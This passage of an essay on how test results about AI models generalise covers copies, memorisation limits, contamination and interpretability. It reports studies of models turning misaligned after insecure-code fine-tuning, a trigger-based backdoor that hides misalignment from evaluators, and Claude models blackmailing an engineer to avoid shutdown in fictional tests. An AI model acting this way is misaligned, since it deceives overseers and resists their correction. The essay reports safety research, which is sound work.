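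Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help with either error. If a model recognises all of them as tests, 10,000 good answers are hardly better evidence than 100 of how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. A clean record therefore becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests, even if their behaviour in ordinary use doesn't change.

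## When design makes the inference stronger

Most of the design choices described so far make a high score weaker evidence of general performance. But design also gives evaluators advantages they don't have with a student or an animal. They can run exact copies of a system, work out how much it could store, search the text it learned from, and retrain it with one thing changed. Each of these can support a conclusion that the system's behaviour alone would not.

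### Identical copies

Suppose a company hires 1,000 programmers and gives one of them 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, all of which she completes correctly. If her failure rate were 1 in 1,000, she would have had only a 5% chance of doing this, so her rate is probably lower. The company has learned very little about the other 999. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of one language model and tests one copy on the 3,000 tasks, the results apply to every copy, because they all have the same weights.

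Copies also allow experiments that don't work well on people. An evaluator can ask one copy a question, change a single word, and ask the new version to a fresh copy that has no memory of the original. A person's answer to the first version would affect their answer to the second.

A success rate measured under stated conditions carries over from one copy of a model to another, but individual results may not. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Copies can also run in different harnesses, or have different text in their context after hours of work. Some companies round a model's weights to save memory, so the copies are no longer quite identical.

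Copies of a model also share its faults. If the model fails on one task in 1,000, and a million copies each do 100 tasks a day, there will be about 100,000 failures a day. A trick that fools one copy will usually fool the others, which is less likely among human programmers.

Aviation relies on a similar inference. A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration examines a new aircraft design, has test pilots fly it, and issues a type certificate if the design meets the rules. It then checks that the manufacturer builds every aircraft to the approved design, without repeating the whole test programme for each one. Copies of a language model support this inference better than aircraft do, because anyone with two files of weights can confirm in minutes that they match exactly, whereas two aircraft of the same design differ slightly and wear out.

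The comparison with aircraft certification works less well for the range of conditions. A type certificate comes with limits on speed, weight and altitude, and engineers can calculate fairly well how an aircraft will behave between the points they tested. AI tasks have no agreed equivalent of speed or altitude, although ADeLe's demand ratings are an attempt at one.

The comparison with aircraft certification works worst when a developer updates an AI model. An aircraft manufacturer that changes a certified design has to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, still meet the rules. This is manageable because engineers mostly know which parts affect which. They know, for example, that new seat covers don't alter the wing. Even so, Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as a change to an existing type, and investigators later found that the company and the regulator had not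 properly assessed new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths.

Fine-tuning can alter any of a network's weights, and nobody can yet list in advance which behaviours will change. After an update, the old results describe a similar but different model. To find out how similar, evaluators have to run tests again, including tests of things the developer didn't mean to change. Users may not know they need new results, because a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

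### A stored answer for every conversation

Knowing how a system could not have produced its answers is useful for inferring its performance on untested tasks from its performance on tested ones. Having identical copies of the system does not help with this inference.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines programmers who list every exchange that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, picks one, and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for exchanges that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence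 of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking.

If Block is right, Simon's point about counting devices also holds for conversation, so two systems could give the same answers on every possible test even though one works them out and the other looks them up.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. This is his reply to an objection he raises himself, that the machine would be impossibly large. He supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways.

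The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that point, but argues in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) that a very weak assumption about physics is enough to rule out the machine in practice.

The first goes from a sample to the whole. Suppose a judge picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and a system replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. The chance of this happening if the system could handle only half of all possible conversations is at most

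e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. So the judge can be nearly certain that the system would do well on a large share of the conversations that nobody tried.

The second step concerns storage. Storing answers to the conversations in the test takes space in proportion to their number, but storing answers to half of all possible conversations takes space that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, generously allows the universe 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage. At about 5 bits per word, a machine of that size would run out of space after some 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. With a more realistic memory, a mile in radius and holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

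Block is right that behaviour alone doesn't rule out his machine, and Shieber is right that behaviour together with a limit on storage does.

For a language model, the limit is far tighter than the size of the universe. Take prompts of 20 words, with 1,000 possible words at each place:

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible prompts

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on random strings to measure how much they could store. Random strings follow no rule, so a network can retain information about them only by memorising it. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits. Even if each reply took up only one bit, the model could store replies to only about one prompt in 3 × 10⁴⁷.

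The networks in that measurement had at most about 7 million weights, so applying it to a trillion weights is a long extrapolation. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight across several studies, and an error of a factor of a million would not change the conclusion here. Outsiders therefore don't need to know the exact size of a company's model. Evaluators would have no comparable limit for an animal or a person, because nobody knows how much a brain can store.

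Most of the 10⁶⁰ prompts are gibberish, so the count is weaker evidence against lookup than it appears. Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences. Storing a 20-word reply to each, at 5 bits per word, would take about 28,000 times the model's capacity, but with a lower estimate the replies might fit. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences of two meaningful sentences, which is again too many for lookup. The argument is therefore much stronger for long exchanges and long pieces of work than for single short questions.

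The count rules out a model that does well on a large share of all long prompts by looking up whole answers, but not one that has memorised the test. Storing all 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified would use less than a millionth of a trillion-weight model's capacity if each fix took 2,000 bits. Shieber's first step requires questions that are random and secret. He compares a conversation that breaks this rule to a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only what the program can handle.

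Real questions aren't a random sample of possible ones either. Suppose a million common questions make up half of what people ask a chatbot. Storing a 1,000-bit answer to each would take about 0.03% of the same model. The model could then answer half the questions it gets by lookup and still be useless for new problems.

Many methods also fall between looking up whole answers and real competence. Block mentions a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. Anyone who typed a sentence about their father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" One rule like this covers an enormous number of sentences and takes up hardly any space. Limited storage forces a network to use rules, but they could be as crude as Weizenbaum's.

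The storage limit also applies only to what is inside the system. Block describes a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Models that copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from projects' change histories did something similar, and a model that can search the web might too. An evaluator relying on the storage limit therefore has to know what the system was connected to.

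### Known training data

A model has enough capacity to memorise a test, so it helps to know whether it had the chance. A developer who can show that a task was absent from the training data rules out memorising. In the invented figures from the start, this raised the likelihood ratio of a pass from 9 to 45. A search that catches only three quarters of memorised tasks would still raise it to about 22.

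Designers can strengthen the inference by training a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers asked models trained on the old text to write functions in Python, which dates from 1991. They put a few example functions in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of the problems, though far fewer than models trained on the web did.

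All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet. The talkie model wrote the decoding function by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

This would be almost no evidence if the model had been trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. But the model has probably never seen a program, so it is some evidence that the model can work out a pattern from a few examples. Levine and colleagues think it suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That seems too generous, because a model that copied the example and sometimes got a character wrong might also make the right change in 100 attempts. The success rate on a first attempt would be more informative.

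Some later information also got past the cut-off, because old documents can carry the wrong date or a modern introduction. As a result, the model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. This leak probably doesn't explain the coding result, since a modern introduction to an old book is unlikely to include Python. But it would matter a lot if somebody used the model to test whether a reader in 1930 could have predicted the war.

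Researchers can look for later text that leaked into the training data by questioning the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events and treats correct answers about anything after 1913 as a sign of such leaks. But a model can pass this kind of check even if its data are not clean, so researchers also have to inspect the data. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as older than 1840. An audit of the books still found later material after cleaning, and none of the tests on the model revealed it.

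A few developers publish all the data their models were trained on, which lets researchers check whether test items appeared in it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used one such model family, OLMo 2, to study false beliefs. In a typical item, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do it in half the items. The model then completes either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". There are 192 versions, and the researchers checked that none of them was in the training data.

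These are the shares of correct answers at the end of pretraining:

| Model size (billion weights) | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

The largest model gets only 35% right when Ed saw the keys move and the sentence says "thinks". An evaluator who saw only the first column would miss this and conclude that the model is excellent at working out what other people believe, and would know that it had not memorised the items. For comparison, people got 83% of the false-belief items right in an earlier study. The crude rule that "thinks" means the person is mistaken would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the third, and the two larger models' scores are fairly close to that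 pattern.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the model learned the general format of such stories, which are common in psychology, and how people use the word "think". Knowing that the exact items were absent from the training data therefore rules out recall of the answers, but not familiarity with the type of question. The true-belief items revealed the problem, and an evaluator could have used them without access to that data. The open data still made the result easier to interpret, because nobody can explain the 98% by saying the model had seen those items.

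Failing to find a test in the training data is stronger evidence that it wasn't there when the search was more thorough. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked known links to the test, rather than searching all the text, for the part of the data that came from a general web crawl. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) describes a fuller check that compared every sentence of an unpublished collection with OLMo 2's whole released training set. The search in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) covered 8.3 tebibytes and found overlaps of at least 40 words, but could miss shorter or reworded ones. Software for removing test items can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the first version of its developers' tool missed an entire benchmark because of an error in preparing the text.

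The companies with the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' word or on tests newer than the model. Disclosure might be a credible signal of clean data, since a developer whose data are clean has less to lose by disclosing them. But a company with clean data may also keep them private to avoid copyright claims or to stop rivals copying its methods, so nondisclosure is only weak evidence of contamination.

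### When one trained trait changes others

Even with clean data, an evaluator still has to ask whether a tested trait is related to the untested ones. Developers can investigate this with an experiment that would be impossible with people. They can take two copies of a model, train one on a single narrow behaviour, and see what else changes.

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

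The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a fairer estimate of how far the change spread.

Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So training on insecure code alone was not enough to produce the change. The model probably learned something more general, such as what sort of character the assistant has, from examples of an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

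This makes some tests more valuable to an evaluator than they look. If a model secretly puts security holes into a customer's code, that is a reason to worry about the medical advice it gives. Before these experiments, an evaluator could reasonably have treated the code as an isolated fault. The evidence is far from conclusive, since most of the fine-tuned model's answers to the wider set of questions were still harmless. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as varying from question to question.

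A test can miss a trait even when the trait has spread widely. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular trigger, and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions with the trigger, but less than 0.1% of the time without it. An evaluator who didn't know about the trigger would have found almost no misalignment.

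Good behaviour can also spread, but whether it does seems to depend on how developers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Their main test averaged results from three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included them.

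The researchers first tried the most direct approach, writing thousands of scenarios like those in the test. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses. They then tried better responses, more data, and a quite different set of conversations, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned responses on the test |
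|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows both misbehave about 1% of the time on the test, but they differed on a separate automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit, whereas the model trained on advice did best of all on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

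In the earlier formula, training on cases like the test mostly added to T, the points that come from targeting, while training on advice added more to G. The two models' scores alone would give an evaluator no basis for telling them apart, but also knowing how the developers had trained them would give good reason to trust the second model more in a new situation.

The advice had to be good for the training to work. The developers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone. They also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about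 AI systems behaving well, none of which contained examples of the test situation.

The company that makes the models produced these results using its own test and audit, mostly on models that are now several generations old. The researchers also compared many versions of their training data on the test, so some of the improvement there may be luck. The audit is a partial check against this, and a released model provides another. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those cases.

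So some trained traits do spread, but an evaluator can't assume that a particular one has. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A developer who discloses only the fine-tuning data may therefore leave out information an evaluator needs to predict the model's behaviour in untested situations.

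## What evidence from inside a network adds

Two models can go through identical fine-tuning and still end up with different values, so a developer can't fully tell from training records what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can also examine the network, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do. They look for mechanisms, the parts and operations that produce a given behaviour. These develop during training without anyone designing them, so researchers must work them out by experiment.

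### The induction head

One of the best-understood mechanisms in language models copies a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It depends on attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the ones before it, then collects information mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. A model has several heads in each layer, and later layers work on the output of earlier ones.

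Suppose a story introduces a chemist called Orla Venwick, and a few pages later the model reaches the word "Orla" again. If each word is one token, the process goes like this:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* looks back one place from every token. At the first "Venwick", it records that the token before was "Orla".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Orla", an *induction head* looks for a token that came straight after an "Orla", and finds "Venwick".
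3. The induction head copies "Venwick" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next word.

Together the two heads form an induction circuit. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so a one-layer network couldn't contain this circuit. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

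### From tested inputs to untested ones

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 passages that each mention a famous person twice, and the model completes the second mention correctly every time. The evaluator can't tell from the score whether the model is copying the name from the passage or recalling it from pretraining. If a researcher shows that the induction circuit produced the answers, the evaluator can expect the model to complete invented names, part numbers and random strings too, because the circuit matches repeated tokens whatever they are.

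The mechanism also indicates when the behaviour should fail. The circuit can't help with a name's first appearance, or with one whose earlier mention is outside the text the model can take in. If the story has two Orlas with different surnames, the circuit may copy the wrong surname.

The argument for projecting a behaviour from its mechanism goes roughly as follows:

1. Mechanism C produces behaviour B on the tested inputs.
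2. C works in the same way on every input of a certain kind, tested or not.
3. On untested inputs of that kind, nothing else in the network overrides C.
4. So the network will show B on those inputs too.

If the premises hold, C is the kind of shared cause that makes copper's properties projectible and that Borsboom's causal account of validity requires. Researchers can test premise 1 by switching off the parts thought to matter to see whether the behaviour disappears, then switching off everything else instead to see whether it survives. Premise 2 often follows from how the parts work, as it does for parts that match repeated tokens.

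Premise 3 is the hardest to support because it is a claim about the whole network. A model may have memorised a famous phrase so well that it finishes the phrase in the usual way even when the text has just given a different version. In the insecure-code experiment, one model misbehaved mostly when its prompt contained a trigger. A researcher who had correctly explained the model's behaviour without the trigger would have learned nothing about what caused the misbehaviour with it.

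Small networks provide a clear example of how researchers can learn things by looking inside a network that they would miss from its score. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to take two shuffles of five items and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Across 50 random seeds (different random starting weights), the networks quickly got the training examples right, but only much later could they do the rest. In the network the researchers studied most closely, one component of its eventual method appeared after about 250 passes through the data and another after about 50,000. The training score was little help in following this progress, but the researchers could measure it in the weights and outputs.

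A few unseen examples would also have exposed the memorising, with much less work. So internal evidence is most useful when good unseen tests are hard to get. For example, evaluators can't easily stage a real emergency, guess a secret trigger, or be sure that a model won't recognise a situation as a test.

### Rats, mice and the extrapolator's circle

Identical copies of a model share every mechanism, but evaluators usually want to draw conclusions about models that are not copies. They may have studied a small open model and want to know about a larger one, or studied last year's version and want to predict this year's. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries*, using examples from biology and social science. Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and suggests that many problems in research on language models are also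 problems of extrapolation.

Toxicologists give rats chemicals that they can't ethically give to people. The simplest way to extrapolate from the results, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that what holds in rats also holds in people unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the two species, since nobody has yet found a reason for doubt.

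Requiring the same mechanism in rats and people leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To check that people have the mechanism, researchers would have to study it in people, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the rats.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of the process in the animal, then compare the two species only at the steps where an important difference is likely to show. Sometimes they need to compare only one late step. If any earlier difference would have to show up there, and the two species match, then the earlier steps must be similar enough.

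Steel's main case concerns aflatoxins, mould poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get more cancer, but this correlation might have another cause. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. DNA damage in human cells also resembled the damage in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to people without running the whole experiment on people.

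Human cells also showed more of this DNA damage than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in people. But Trott points out that the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the dish might account for the difference.

For AI, how serious the circle is depends on access to the weights. A researcher who has the second model's weights can look for the mechanism directly, so studying the first model mainly saves time. If a company keeps the weights secret, outsiders can compare only the models' behaviour and what they know about the design, but they can still choose tests that would expose a difference. A model that completes a famous name may be copying it from the prompt or recalling it from training. Completing a long random string that appeared earlier in the prompt requires copying, since no model could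 have memorised the string. Success on this test would show that the second model copies from its prompt, but not that it uses an induction head to do so.

Extrapolation can also fail because somebody changes the system. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, almost everyone was better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. A correct account of the village before the project would not have predicted its economy afterwards. Similarly, further training can change a mechanism that researchers have found in a model. And if developers use an internal measure as a training target, it also becomes a chosen property and therefore weaker evidence, just as a targeted test score does.

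### Five ways for circuits to correspond

To find out whether two models share a circuit, researchers need to decide what would count as the same circuit. This isn't obvious, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks with the same design may do the same job with head 2 in one and head 7 in the other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits can correspond:

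- *Functional*: they do the same job.
- *Positional*: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Developmental*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relational*: they connect to other parts in the same way, as an induction head does to a previous-token head.
- *Configurational*: their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

Only the functional correspondence is necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The others can make the claim more convincing and help researchers describe exactly how two models differ. Induction heads in different models match well on the first four correspondences. They appear in models of many sizes, develop similarly during training, depend on the same kind of partner head, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

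Trott tested two of the correspondences, developmental and positional, on heads that look back one token. The models came from Pythia, a family that its developers released for research. Trott used four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each of these four comes in nine versions that differ only in their random seed, and Trott examined every version at 16 points in training. At each point, the model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words, and Trott scored every head with

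R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is the weight the head gives at token i to the previous token. The sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always gave all its weight to the previous token would score 1.

In models of all four sizes, heads with high scores appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training text. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more abruptly, and reached higher scores.

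The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest models, they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they tended only loosely towards the middle layers, and later layers had less backward-looking attention.

This is good evidence that training produces such heads on a regular schedule, at least within one family of small models trained on the same text. Trott also reports correlations of 0.99 between the training curves of same-sized models and 0.95 between those of different sizes. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times. The study also measured only where the heads attend, and Trott acknowledges that it didn't test whether the models use these heads to make their predictions.

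### From design to mechanism

Trott's larger proposal is to map design properties, such as a model's size, architecture and training data, to the mechanisms they produce. With a good enough map, researchers could predict which models share a mechanism and in which respects. This would help outsiders most, because they may know roughly how a company built its model even if they can't see inside it.

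Multiple seeds help in drawing such a map because they separate the effects of design from those of chance. The nine versions of each model that Trott used share every design choice, so if the heads appear in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, the design didn't determine the layer. If the heads appear at about the same time in all nine, something in the design or the training data probably determined the timing.

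Trott expects mechanisms to generalise best when they work directly on tokens and help with the training objective. Copying repeated sequences is a good example, because text often repeats itself and copying helps any model predict what comes next. It is less clear that "honesty" or "planning" will correspond to one mechanism, because people devised those categories to describe people.

Few developers release several seeds of a model, and existing models are a poor sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. The map seems necessary even if automated tools can soon find the circuits in each new model directly. Trott thinks, probably rightly, that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar, if only to make sense of all the results. Outsiders also couldn't run those tools on a secret model.

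### Do networks find the same solution?

If every network trained on a task found the same solution, researchers could study one network and apply what they learned to the others. Chughtai and colleagues divided this idea, called universality, into a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that networks trained in similar ways have the same circuits, while the weak version holds only that they follow the same principles, which each network may carry out in a somewhat arbitrary way.

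On the shuffling task, they concluded that every network used one general method. It turns the two shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c has the same effect as a followed by b. There are several suitable sets of matrices, and networks differed in which sets they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took this as support for weak universality and evidence against the strong version.

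As evidence for the method, the researchers found that two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one network's 120 outputs. When they kept only those patterns, the network's error on new examples fell by 70%.

The method was still probably wrong. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later reverse-engineered networks trained in the same way and found a different mechanism. These networks sorted shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first item to third place. The earlier evidence had shown which patterns were in the output, but more than one mechanism can produce those patterns.

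Earlier research on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, had also found that networks can learn different methods for the same task. Some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, a method researchers call the clock. Others average the two points, which researchers call the pizza. Training settings could determine which method a network learned, and some networks contained both.

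McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these are versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 35 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, it must be 17. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 17 fits both. The networks combine approximate information in a similar way. One group of neurons arranges the numbers around a circle in one order and responds to those near the right answer. Another group uses a different order, which gives the right answer different neighbours, so only the right answer gets a strong response from every group.

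The theory also predicts how many circles a network needs. If it picks them at random, the right answer will beat every wrong one by a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, when the number of circles m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is how many numbers there are on the clock face, and ρ is now a probability, not a matrix. For a probability of 0.9 and a lead of 10%, six circles are enough for 113 numbers, and nine are enough for 10,000. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on clock faces of very different sizes and found that the number of circles did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

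Whether networks share a solution depends on how closely one looks. They differ in their particular circles, and some use the clock algorithm while others use the pizza algorithm, but they seem to share the strategy of combining approximate clues. A vague enough description could make any two networks that add correctly count as sharing a solution, since both compute sums. The abstract algorithm is more specific because it predicts the number of circles, which correct answers alone do not predict.

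The level of detail an evaluator needs depends on the claim. The shared strategy is a good reason to expect correct answers to untested sums, but to predict which sums a particular network is most likely to get wrong, the evaluator would need to know which circles it uses.

### Many explanations for one network

Stander's result raises the worry that evidence from inside a network may fit several incompatible explanations, just as a test score does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods always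 give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then tried the field's two main strategies for explaining it:

- They looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, then interpreted the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.
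- They started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. The researchers suggest that a network with more to do has less spare capacity. This may be encouraging for language models, but these toy networks are too different from them to show that the same effect occurs there.

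Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting and controlling the network. For an evaluator, this is a good reply if all the explanations that fit the evidence make the same predictions across the stated range of tasks, because only then can the evaluator safely project a behaviour. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 45,000 explanations make the same predictions on them, so it doesn't matter which is true. With a language model, two explanations can agree on every input that researchers have tried and disagree on others. This is Goodman's problem of "green" and "grue" again, applied to mechanisms instead of emeralds. Where the explanations disagree, they at least show which inputs to test next.

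Explanations can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed related to the people's emotions. The result was a statistical error caused by running many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method gives a convincing explanation for 90% of networks that contain a mechanism and 60% of networks that don't, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the same as a pass on the heavily targeted test in the earlier example. Researchers can easily estimate the second figure by also running the method on untrained networks.

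### Narrow circuits and broad abilities

Researchers best understand the mechanisms behind narrow behaviours, such as repeating a sequence or adding on a clock face. The engineering director wanted to know whether a model could fix bugs in unfamiliar software, which involves reading code, forming a hypothesis, running tests and revising the fix. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model does all that. Even for induction heads, Trott notes that researchers still debate how directly they contribute to in-context learning.

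Attempts to map whole models have had mixed results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same AI reported different results, and many components were less specific than their labels suggested. One labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to seemingly unrelated text.

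Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two directions, or poles, separately. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that in his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles seemed to have one main job and about 7% seemed to have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had judged only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers Cammarata's work important but warns that the 2023 figure and the new ones aren't directly comparable. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job.

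If he is right, explaining large models will be easier than many researchers feared. But an evaluator who knew what each neuron responds to would still need to know how thousands of them combine when the model repairs a program.

The labels researchers give neurons are also inferences from the inputs they tested. One of Cammarata's neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who had tested it only on words containing those letters would have given it a sensible label but wrongly predicted that it wouldn't respond to the phrase.

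### Translating internal activity into text

Evaluators can also use internal evidence without explaining a whole mechanism. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One takes a snapshot of another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve during training.

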